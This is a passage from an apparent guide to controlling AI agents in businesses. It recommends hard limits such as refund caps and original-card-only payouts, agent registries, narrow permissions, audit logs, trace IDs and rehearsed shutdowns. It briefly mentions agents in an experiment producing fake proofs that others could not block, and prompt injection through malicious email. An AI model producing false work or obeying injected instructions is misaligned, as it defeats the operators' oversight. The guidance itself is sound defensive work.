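But visibility alone doesn't stop anything. The agents that objected to the fake proofs in DeepMind's experiment couldn't block them. Cloudflare's Salesforce logs contained the Drift thief's calls from the first login, but the thief still had more than four days to reach the main export. In both cases, nothing connected the information to a control that could stop the activity.

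The statement is also too strong if taken literally, because some limits work on agents that nobody has found. If the payments product pays refunds only to the original card, that rule applies equally to the support agent, an unregistered agent on a laptop and a thief with a stolen key. TechInformed describes a broader limit in guidance from six agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, which says operators should keep a trusted registry and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. This keeps out an unknown agent with its own key, but not one using an employee's session. A company should therefore set such limits without waiting for a complete inventory, which it may never have.

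### What to build first

A small firm with one or two agents already knows what it runs. It probably has nobody to watch a dashboard, so it should start with limits that work unattended:

1. Decide whether the task needs an agent at all. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value steps. A web form and six lines of fixed rules could handle many refunds with no risk of prompt injection.
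2. Set a daily cap in the payments product and allow refunds only to the original card.
3. Give the agent its own account with narrow permissions. Write down its owner, a deputy and how to switch it off.
4. Turn on the audit logs and export them before they expire.
5. Trace every refund with its content, and put the trace ID in the payment reference.
6. Plant one bad refund and rehearse one shutdown every few months.

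A content filter can wait unless the model provider includes one, since the refund rules already limit what a malicious email can achieve.

A large firm doesn't know about all its agents, and finding them will take months. In the first few weeks, it should limit payments, bulk exports and deletions in the systems that carry them out, and require an administrator's approval for any outside app that requests broad access. Meanwhile, it can build an inventory of its agents, starting with those that can move money or read customer data.

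The next job is to agree on the identifiers, the time format and the rules for passing a trace ID between products, which is much easier with 20 agents than with 300. A central store and cross-agent detection are worth paying for only after that, because a search by order number will miss any record that doesn't contain one. The firm also needs people on call who have the authority to stop an agent at night without first finding its owner.

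Connections with partners can come last, because they need the other side's cooperation. A firm with 2,000 suppliers could begin with the 20 that receive most of its agents' orders and ask each for a signed reply and a task number.
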